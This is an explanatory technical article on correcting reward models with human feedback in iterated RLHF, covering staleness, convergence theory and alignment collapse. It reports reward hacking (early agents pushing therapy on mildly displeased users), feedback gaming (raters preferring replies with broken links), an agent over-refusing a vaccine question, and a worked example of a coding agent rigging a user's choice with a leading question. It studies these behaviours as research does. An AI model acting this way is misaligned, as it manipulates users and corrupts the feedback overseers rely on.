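# Recalibrating reward models from human feedback on deployed agents

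## How a reward model is corrected from judgements of deployed behaviour

A reward model scores an AI agent's behaviour in place of people. An agent in training makes far more attempts than people could grade, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and adjust the agent until its behaviour scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its modern form goes back to experiments that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. Technical papers call the agent's rule of behaviour, which training changes, its "policy".

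Developers want to maximise true utility, meaning what people would want if they had full information, but nobody can measure that directly, so a reward model's scores only approximate it. The model is first trained on a sample of judgements that particular people made about particular behaviour, and it can be badly wrong outside that sample. Once the agent is in use, users provide better evidence when they rate answers, undo edits, ask the same thing again or give up. Recalibration means using such evidence to correct the reward model, so that its scores match fresh human judgements of current behaviour. In iterated RLHF, developers then retrain the agent on the corrected scores, collect judgements of the new version and repeat the process.

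### One turn of the loop

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in unusual detail on a live product, Meta's collection of user-made chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team mainly targeted engagement (how many people chat, and how much), which is much narrower than true utility, but the method is general.

Each round begins with the current agent talking to users while the company logs the conversations. There are far too many to judge, so a pipeline selects a sample. It filters out material that fails privacy and safety rules, then uses clustering to drop near-duplicate prompts. Quotas limit each character to 3% of the sample and require at least 10% to be opening exchanges. These choices matter because annotators never see faults that the sampling leaves out.

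For each item in the sample, annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. They answer set questions (such as whether a reply is a needless refusal or a stock phrase), rank pairs of replies and rewrite poor ones. Some work from logs, while others chat with the character and judge it turn by turn. The developers discard pairs that differ too much in length or in the number of emojis, because a reward model trained on them can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

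The developers then refit the reward model on the old and new judgements together before updating the agent. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a system for placing advertisements in chatbot answers, alternates the two updates more strictly. It freezes the language model while that model serves users and the reward model updates, then freezes the reward model while the language model updates. *G-CAST* (2026), a system for e-commerce agents, adds a check between the two updates. A proposed change to the reward must specify the scoring error it corrects and pass offline validation before any training uses it.

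Meta's team then checked the new agent by running standard benchmarks, counting refusals and formatting faults, and measuring how often the reward models scored its replies above the old version's on conversations kept out of the training data. A candidate that passed typically went into a week-long A/B test, in which a random tenth of users got the new version and another tenth kept the current one. If the new version goes into general use, its conversations supply the data for the next round.

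### What different judgements tell the reward model

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats every form of feedback as a person's choice from a set of options, whether they are picking one of two runs (complete attempts at a task), giving a number on a scale, or changing a run. Very different kinds of feedback can then be described in the same way, although they provide different information.

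| Form | What the person does | What it tells the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two runs | Which should score higher, but not whether either was any good |
| Rating | Gives one run a number or a thumb up or down | A level of quality, on a scale that varies between people |
| Correction | Edits what the agent produced | The edited version should score above the original, and the edit shows where the fault lay |
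| Takeover | Stops the agent and finishes the task | The run had probably gone wrong by then, and the person's continuation deserves a high score |
| Implicit feedback | Keeps an edit, repeats a request, leaves | A likely sign of satisfaction or annoyance, mixed with everything else that affects what people do |

Comparisons are the main form of feedback. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people find them easier to give than ratings, and they suffer less from bias and inconsistency, though each one carries little information. Raters also grade against what the agent usually does, so the same answer may earn a lower rating after the agent has improved. Corrections and takeovers carry more information. According to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), developers can train the agent to imitate a human demonstration directly, or give the demonstration the highest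 possible reward when they fit the reward model. They can use a takeover in the same ways, since it is a demonstration that starts partway through a task.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, point out that a user of a deployed agent may judge only one result, so nobody compares two attempts at the same task. To get comparisons, Meta's team generated alternative replies to logged conversations and had annotators rank them. Tan and colleagues instead have the agent, while idle, repeat the task in saved copies of the workspace and grade the extra attempts against a rubric built around the user's one verdict. This needs no annotators, but the grades are the model's own and add no human evidence.

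*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) considers agents that decide for themselves when to offer help. If an agent makes a bad offer, the rejection can be logged, but if it wrongly stays silent, there is nothing to log. A reward built on acceptances will favour moments when people readily accept help over moments when they need it.

### Loops with and without a learned reward model

Some systems learn from users without a reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the agent to show a suggestion only when *p*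 is above 0.25. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up, where a plug-in records a rejection if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also started from a spontaneous reaction, the heart that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a reply. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages. The team fitted a classifier to predict them and trained the agent on its predictions, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

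A learned reward model can score any number of answers that no user has seen. This makes intensive training possible, but it also lets the agent drift towards answers that the model scores wrongly. A direct signal comes from new user behaviour each time, so there is no fitted scorer to go out of date. However, it covers only what users encountered, and it rewards the agent for bad code if users accept it. Developers correct this kind of loop by rewriting the rule that converts user events into rewards. Most of what follows concerns learned reward models.

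### From judgements to scores, and from scores to behaviour

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, developers take a dataset $D$ of pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and minimise the loss

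$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\!\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For each pair of answers, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model gave that answer 88%, the loss is about 0.13. If it gave the other answer 88%, the loss is about 2.1, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. In the version of iterated RLHF that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents, each round adds a comparison between answers from the current policy and refits the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

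The formula uses only differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a score is not an absolute grade. This caused a problem when Meta's team looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations routinely scored lower, and role-play and romantic chats were over-represented by a factor of four. The team switched to picking prompts for which the scores of several candidate replies varied most.

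The agent's training then maximises the expected score minus a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the agent as it stood before this round:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. The problem has an exact solution, which follows from the relation between score and policy in Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*:

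$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scored answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how small errors in score can cause large changes in behaviour, and why an answer the reference model almost never gives will stay rare unless its score is very high. Li and colleagues conclude from this that if developers gather judgements only on what the agent happens to produce, the best answer may never come up.

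### Calibration, and what rescaling cannot repair

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted preference rates match the real ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped pairs of answers by score margin, Δ, and plotted how often people had chosen the higher-scored answer against the predicted rate, 1/(1 + e^−Δ). Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness closely matched the predicted rates, while those trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. The result holds for answers like those in the training data, but calibration got worse at higher scores.

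Suppose a reward model scores a deployed agent's answers 2.0 above the alternatives. It then predicts that people will prefer the agent's answers 88% of the time. When developers ask people to choose, they prefer those answers only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.4. Multiplying every score by 0.2 is an obvious repair. It lowers the margin to 0.4 and the prediction to 60%, so the reward model is right on average.

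Multiplying every score by 0.2 does not change how the answers rank. In the solution for the trained agent, $e^{0.2r/\beta}$ equals $e^{r/(5\beta)}$, so retraining on the smaller scores gives exactly the agent that the old scores would have given under a KL penalty five times as strong. The new agent stays closer to its reference model and follows the same reward errors less strongly, but it also loses some real improvement. *Controllable AI* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty limits drift but does not repair a stale or exploitable reward.

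The average can also hide two different groups. Suppose half of those answers are good and people prefer them 88% of the time, as predicted, while the other half use a trick that raises the reward model's score and people prefer them only 32% of the time. Together they give 60%. After rescaling, the reward model predicts 60% for both groups, which is too low for the good answers and too high for the ones that use the trick. The latter need a negative margin, about −0.75, but rescaling multiplies the margin by a positive number, so it can't change the sign. People have to judge enough answers that use the trick for the refit to separate the two groups.

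Overoptimisation is training an agent past the point where a higher reward model score still means higher true utility. Bai and colleagues tested for it by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting a reward model to each half, training an agent against one model and tracking its score on the other. The two scores rose together at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the reward model used in training giving the higher score. The test is imperfect because two reward models fitted to similar data can make the same mistake. Simulations have since traced such score curves in more detail.

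Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure reward, instead of doing the task well. Some of Anthropic's early agents came close to this when they urged therapy or professional help on anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two replies. This gave the reward model plenty of evidence about what to avoid but little about what a good reply to a sensitive request looks like, so generic cautious replies scored very well.

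Feedback gaming is behaviour that gets good feedback by influencing or misleading the person who gives it. The agent need not intend this, since training strengthens whatever people rewarded. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but the crowdworkers still often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model that gave such replies high scores would be calibrated to those judgements. Recalibration can expose a reward hack when fresh judgements differ from the model's scores, but it misses cases like this one, where the judgements are mistaken and match the scores.

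### Why scores go stale, and how often loops run

Retraining an agent can itself make its reward model out of date. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that the reward model is trained on data from the agent before optimisation, and that optimisation then changes what the agent produces. The reward model then has to score outputs unlike any in its training set. Tasks, users and users' tastes also change. For example, an online shop may give its agent new tools or procedures. *Controllable AI* describes one remedy for changing tastes, which is to reduce the weight of judgements exponentially as they age.

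Nie and colleagues measured the effect by testing reward models from four dates in late 2024, each on comparisons from four successive batches. The figures are the percentages of pairs of replies in logged conversations that the reward model ordered the same way as the annotators. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model includes data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
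|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model loses about 15 points of accuracy within a month and then hardly changes, so the loss seems to reflect a difference between any one batch and the next more than gradual ageing. Refitting restores the accuracy without reducing it on older batches. On judgements from live chats with annotators, the September model fell from 60.8% to roughly chance. The table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from changes in the agent and how much from changes in the users or annotators, and it may overstate the gain from refitting. In another of the team's experiments, newly trained reward models reached only about 60% on held-out pairs that each had one annotator's label, so the high figures may partly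 reflect pairs that the models had already seen.

The time between updates ranges from hours to months. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that releasing a version of Cursor's suggestion model and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives about five hours for the company's coding agent. Meta released eight versions of its chat characters between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. According to the Cursor Tab team, most other providers release a new model every few months. Speed matters especially for direct loops because their updates rely on on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the agent that is in training, and each update makes the previous data slightly out of date. A learned reward model can score new outputs between refits, so fresh feedback is needed less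 often, but the reward model becomes outdated in the meantime.

Anthropic updated its reward models roughly weekly for about five weeks in 2022, using judgements from crowdworkers instead of the public. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and they suspected that they had too few examples there. They collected more from the newest agent because it had been trained to score highly. Each round, they mixed the new comparisons, which totalled 22,000, with older data to train new reward models and agents. Because RLHF tends to make an agent's answers less varied, they gave the crowdworkers access to several versions of the agent at once.

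To test whether the fresh data helped, researchers trained two agents with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, and the other drew equally on that model, an improved version and the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the agent trained on the mixture. But their ratings of the loop's agents did not match the reward models' predictions, and the judging had become harder. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between the original model's answers and 67% of those from the loop.

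## The mathematics of repeated retraining

The natural way to correct outdated scores is to refit the reward model on new human judgements. But the old scores influenced those judgements, because they determined what the agent learned to do and therefore what people saw and rated. Repeated refitting may not converge, and if it does, it may not converge to the right scores. The mathematics is simplest when people judge sincerely and the agent does not try to influence them, so we consider that case first.

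### A loop with one number

Suppose a reward model has only one thing to learn, the value of a chatty style of answer. Averaged over everyone the developers want to serve, the true value is 1. The higher the score, the more often the agent answers in this style. People who dislike it drift away, and the average rating from those who stay goes up. If the rise is proportional to the current score $v_t$, and each refit sets the score to the latest average rating, then

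$$v_{t+1} = 1 + e\,v_t$$

Here $e$ is a coefficient that measures how strongly the current score affects the next batch of ratings. With $e = 0.5$ and a first score of 1, the scores are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With $e = 1.2$ they are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing, because each increase is a fifth larger than the one before. A negative $e$ could arise if people tire of a style as it becomes common. The scores then alternate above and below a fixed value, approaching it if $e$ is above −1 and moving further from it if $e$ is below −1.

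Retraining stops changing $v$ when $v = 1/(1-e)$, which is 2 for $e = 0.5$, double the true value. An ordinary calibration check would miss this error because the reward model predicts an average rating of 2 and the remaining users give an average rating of 2. Collecting more ratings from them would only confirm the wrong value. To discover the error, developers would need evidence from outside the loop, for instance from the people who left.

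### When refitting settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and thereby makes default more likely.

Write $\phi$ for the adjustable parameters of a reward model, and $D(\phi)$ for the distribution of data that results from using it. For RLHF, $D(\phi)$ covers the whole chain from scores to agent to answers to judgements. If $\ell(z;\phi)$ is the loss on one item of data $z$, repeated refitting means

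$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_t)}\left[\ell(z;\phi)\right]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Whether refitting reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $s$ limits how far the data can shift: if two models lie a distance $d$ apart, their data distributions differ by at most $sd$. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.) The strong convexity $c$ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards in every direction. The smoothness $k$ is a maximum on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Refitting converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

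$$s < \frac{c}{k}$$

The proof starts with two reward models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $sd$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $ksd$. Since the loss curves at a rate of at least $c$, its minimum moves by at most $ksd/c$. After one refit, the two models are therefore at most $sk/c$ times as far apart as before. If this factor is below 1, the gap shrinks every round. At a factor of 0.5, the gap falls to less than a thousandth of its original size in ten rounds, while at 0.9 about a third of it may remain. In the one-number loop with squared error, $c$ and $k$ are both 1, so the factor is the size of $e$.

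Perdomo and colleagues show by counterexample that the guarantee can fail if any one of the three conditions is dropped. They also describe a loop with no stable point, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever. When each refit uses a finite sample, their proof requires the sensitivity to be below half the original threshold and guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable point.

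Developers can't use the inequality to test a real reward model, because the theorem requires a strongly convex loss and the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex. A loop that fails the condition may still converge. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which is false if users' tastes have changed in between.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to agents that act over many steps and whose behaviour can change both the rewards and how the environment responds. They added a penalty that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions, and proved that repeated retraining converges if the penalty is strong enough for how sensitive the environment is to the agent's behaviour. The bound is extremely cautious. In an environment with ten states,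 where each later reward counts 90% as much as the one before, a reward sensitivity of just 0.01 calls for a penalty coefficient of about 76,000, which would far outweigh rewards of ordinary size. Mandal and Radanovic (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, later covered a class of larger environments.

### Stable is not the same as best

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the coin then lands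 heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the poor calibration adds.

The stable and optimal points lie close together when the sensitivity is low and the loss curves sharply, but they can also be far apart. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case that satisfies the convergence condition but whose stable point has the highest possible loss after deployment. With a sensitivity of 0.75, each refit multiplies the parameter by 0.75, so it falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and approaches 0. The loss after deployment is $-0.25\phi^2$, which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches its maximum of 0. Each refit makes the deployed model worse even though it minimizes the loss on the current data.

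The same gap exists for agents. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions in which always choosing one is stable, but mixing in the other a quarter of the time earns more. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods in this field all aimed for the stable policy and could therefore miss the best one.

However, aiming for the optimum would not have fixed the chatty reward model. Its stable score of 2 exactly predicts the remaining users' average rating, so it is also optimal by this measure. The ratings no longer represented the people the developers wanted to serve, and no fitting procedure can correct for that without other data.

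### Optimisation pressure and the KL penalty

The coefficient $e$ combines two effects: how much the agent's behaviour responds to a score, and how much the ratings respond to the behaviour. The strength of training controls the first. Suppose the agent chooses between a chatty and a plain answer, which the reference model gives equally often, and the chatty one scores $d$ higher. By the solution for the trained agent given earlier, the share of chatty answers is $\sigma(d/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Near an even split, this share changes by $1/(4\beta)$ per unit of score. If moving from no chatty answers to nothing else would raise the average rating by $b$, then

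$$e \approx \frac{b}{4\beta}$$

With $b = 1$, a penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ gives $e = 0.5$, and the loop settles. Harder optimisation, with $\beta = 0.2$, gives $e = 1.25$, and the loop diverges. The share of chatty answers can't exceed 100%, so in practice the scores would not grow for ever, but the agent would end up giving almost no other kind.

A stronger KL penalty also makes the stable answer less wrong. At $e = 0.1$ the one-number loop settles at 1.11 instead of 2.

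All this assumes a fixed reference model. Developers usually use the agent from the previous round instead, so the penalty limits how far the agent moves in each round but not how far it moves overall. If the scores stay the same for $n$ rounds, the agent's probabilities end up proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(nr/\beta)$, the same as if developers had trained it once with a penalty of $\beta/n$. For example, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ produce the same agent as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

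Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed the choice of reference together with the choice of data. They studied a method that trains the agent directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the loop has the same shape. Let $a$ run from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that is always the latest agent, and let $q$ be the share of the compared answers that come from the latest agent. Rewritten in terms of the KL coefficient $\beta$, their condition for convergence is

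$$a + \frac{q\,\lVert M\rVert}{2\beta} < 1$$

where $M$ is a table of how far each preference rate departs from 50%, and $\lVert M\rVert$ measures its overall size. Suppose people's preferences among three answers go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each answer beating the next 80% of the time. With a fixed reference and only fresh data, the condition guarantees that the agent settles if $\beta$ is above 0.26. Another of their results shows that it oscillates if $\beta$ is below about 0.17. Drawing half the answers from an older, fixed source halves both thresholds. If the reference is always the latest agent, no KL penalty is strong enough to stop the oscillation. Where preferences form a consistent ranking, the same practice eventually leaves the agent giving a single answer every time.

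Chen and colleagues then ran their equations on preference tables, each built from human ratings of four answers to the same prompt. Of these tables, 118 were circular and 4,924 were consistently ranked. Harder updates and a more mobile reference produced larger swings in the circular tables and less variety in the consistent ones. This calculation did not involve training language models. It may also exaggerate how often circles occur, because the researchers picked at random which quality (such as correctness or verbosity) decided each comparison.

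### Leaders and followers

Refitting as described so far is short-sighted because each side responds only to the other as it is now. Game theory offers an alternative, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader anticipates how a follower will respond and commits to a move with that response in mind. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people adapt to a deployed classifier, the performative optimum is the leader's best move in such a game.

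In RLHF, either the reward model or the agent can lead. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, make the reward model the leader. They look for the reward parameters that best explain people's choices between runs of an agent trained on those same parameters, and they criticise standard RLHF for ignoring how the runs depend on the reward model. On simulated robot tasks, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples. But as the coin example shows, a reward model can also do well on such an objective by making people's choices easier to predict.

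STA-RLHF, a 2024 method described in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), uses the opposite order, with the agent leading and the reward model following. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan use the same order in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) and derive what ordinary training leaves out.

### The missing term in the agent's gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the agent's parameters. Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the agent's objective, which is its expected score minus the KL penalty, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ for the reward model's loss on data that the agent generates. Refitting finds the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise $L$. An agent that took the refit into account would maximise $F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, in which $\theta$ appears twice. The chain rule therefore gives two terms:

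$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, so $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ and solving gives

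$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Strong convexity ensures that $H$ has an inverse and that the refit has only one solution.

Gauthier and colleagues show that the far-sighted agent behaves as if it were receiving an adjusted reward for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left\langle \bar g,\; -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)\right\rangle$$

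The second part of the bracket is the answer's influence, the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if the refit gave that answer slightly more weight. The vector $\bar g$ shows how the agent's average score changes with those parameters. Their product measures how much judging this answer would raise or lower the agent's scores in the next round.

Standard iterated RLHF uses only the first term and treats the reward model as fixed. The agent moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time a refit has corrected those scores, the agent may have moved on to other answers that nobody has judged. Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when the loop gets stuck exploiting such errors instead of reaching the behaviour people want.

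Standard training can provably go wrong in a simple case. Suppose an answer is a list of numbers $y$, its score is the weighted sum $w\cdot y$, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2$ stands in for the KL penalty. The agent's best answer is then $y = w/\beta$, which points in the same direction as the weights. A refit on that answer adds some multiple of $y$ to $w$, so it can change the length of the weights but not their direction, and any initial bias toward an irrelevant feature remains. Multiplying every score by 0.2 has the same weakness, but here it arises from the data.

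The length can also be wrong. Apart from the small effect of a term that shrinks the weights, the loop stops when the score of the agent's answer equals its true utility. With the constants from the researchers' simulation, the best answer has a length of 3.46 and a utility of 10, but the loop stops at a length of about 5 and a utility of about 5, even if the weights point in the right direction from the start. The reward model scores this answer correctly, so retraining has no error to correct even though the answer achieves only about half the possible utility.

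The proof does not establish that a far-sighted agent would do better. It would maximise its future score, which is still not true utility. If people judge accurately, the agent has reason to avoid overrated answers, since their scores will fall. But if people can be misled, maximising future score favours answers that mislead them, because the agent can raise its score by changing how it is judged.

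### A correction, and how to estimate it

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds the steering term back with an adjustable weight. Calculating it exactly would mean inverting $H$, which is impractical for a model with millions of parameters. They simplify by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix and considering only how an answer affects its own score. If the reward model learns by squared error, and $U$ is the answer's true utility, the correction becomes

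$$-\left(r - U\right)\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

The last factor measures how easily this score moves when the parameters change. Suppose this factor is 1 and an answer has a score of 8 but a true value of 5, so the correction is −3. With a weight of 0.5, the agent receives 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 for that answer. Another answer with a score of 7 and a true value of 7 gets no correction, so the agent now prefers it. An answer scored below its true value would get a positive correction.

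Developers do not know that the answer's true value is 5, but a refit gives them some information about it. One training step on this answer, with a step size of 0.1, lowers its score by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, from 8 to 7.7. Developers can keep the last two versions of the reward model and subtract the old score from the new one. The result, −0.3, is the correction multiplied by the step size. A weight of 5 instead of 0.5 makes up for the small step and gives 7.7 − (5 × 0.3) = 6.2. For models trained on comparisons, the researchers instead use the error in the predicted preference rate, which would be 0.28 if the model predicted 88% and people chose the answer 60% of the time.

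The shortcut assumes that the refit included the same answer, or one that the model treats similarly. If the agent finds a new trick that no one has judged, both versions of the model may score it 8, which would make the estimated correction zero.

### Tests on a small language model

The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the agent wrote eight short answers to a prompt, the program picked the one with the highest corrected or uncorrected score, and the agent trained to imitate it. The reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama, which also stood in for the human judges. One version of the correction had "oracle" access to the frozen copy's preferences when choosing answers, while the other used only the last two reward models.

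Afterwards each agent answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being shown which agent had written them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with oracle access against standard iterated RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Correction from two reward models against standard iterated RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
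| Oracle access against two reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The first result is clear, but developers could not use that version because it needs the true preferences. The version they could use has a small and uncertain advantage. Nearly half its comparisons were ties, and the p-value of 0.029 comes from a test for improvement only. A two-sided test would give 0.057. All the training used a single random seed.

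No people took part. The frozen Llama's "preferences" depended on the probability it assigned to each answer's wording, which is a poor stand-in for what users want. The judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods, which may have favoured caution. The agent trained with oracle access declined to provide information when asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the standard agent correctly answered that none do. The comparison also leaves out the original model, so it can't show whether standard training had made the agent worse.

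### When collapse is likely

The clearest evidence about the causes of collapse comes from a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues in which they knew the true utility of every answer. They used a small neural network as the reward model and ran the loop for 4,000 rounds. Standard training stayed far from the best achievable utility, while the oracle version of the correction came close.

Two ordinary changes also helped standard training. Collapse largely disappeared when the researchers enlarged the reward model's two layers from 32 units each to 256, so collapse seems most likely when the model lacks the capacity to represent what people want. Keeping every judgement since the start also brought the agent close to the optimum, although increasing the store of recent judgements from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. This is encouraging for teams such as Meta's and Anthropic's,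 which refit on old and new judgements together. It is also consistent with the simulations of Wolf and colleagues, where overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round.

The researchers also checked their derivation's assumption that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, and it failed at all 81 points they tested along one run of the simulation. The simplified correction still pointed in almost the same direction as the one calculated with the inverse of $H$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would be a perfect match). This supports the simplification in a small network, but without strong convexity the full formula isn't guaranteed to be correct either.

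## The mathematics of an agent that can influence its feedback

The convergence results above assume that people judge sincerely and that the agent does not influence them. But a deployed agent talks to the people who rate it, words the questions it asks them, and decides how much of its work they see. It can therefore raise its reward either by doing the task better or by steering people towards standards that are easier to meet.

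Suppose a coding agent asks a user whether to build a quick prototype (goal A) or a thoroughly tested program (goal B). When the agent asks neutrally, users are equally likely to choose A or B. The agent can get a reward of 10 under A but only 2 under B, because B is harder. Its expected reward from asking neutrally is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. If it asks a leading question that always gets the user to choose A, it can get 10, so it gains 4 by rigging the choice.

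The leading question leaves users worse off on average. If a prototype is worth nothing to users who would have chosen B if asked honestly, average true utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, compared with 6 for an honest question. The logs would not reveal the loss, because they would show users who asked for a prototype and got a good one.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their goal from people while already pursuing it. Write $h$ for the complete record of an interaction. A learning process gives each possible reward function a probability that depends on $h$, and $e(h)$ is the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point $h_m$ in the interaction,

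$$\mathbb{E}\left[e(h)\mid h_m,\pi\right]\ \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Otherwise it is *riggable*. The coding agent's learning is riggable because the neutral question produces $\tfrac12 R_A+\tfrac12 R_B$ on average, while the leading question produces $R_A$.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment, $\mu$, settle the goal and the record merely provides evidence about those facts:

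$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The coding agent would meet this condition if its goal were whatever the user had written in a note before the conversation began. The agent could learn the note's contents, but its actions could not change them.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's estimate $P(\mu\mid h)$ may rise or fall with new evidence, but the average of its possible future values equals its present value, whatever the agent does. The average goal therefore can't depend on the policy.

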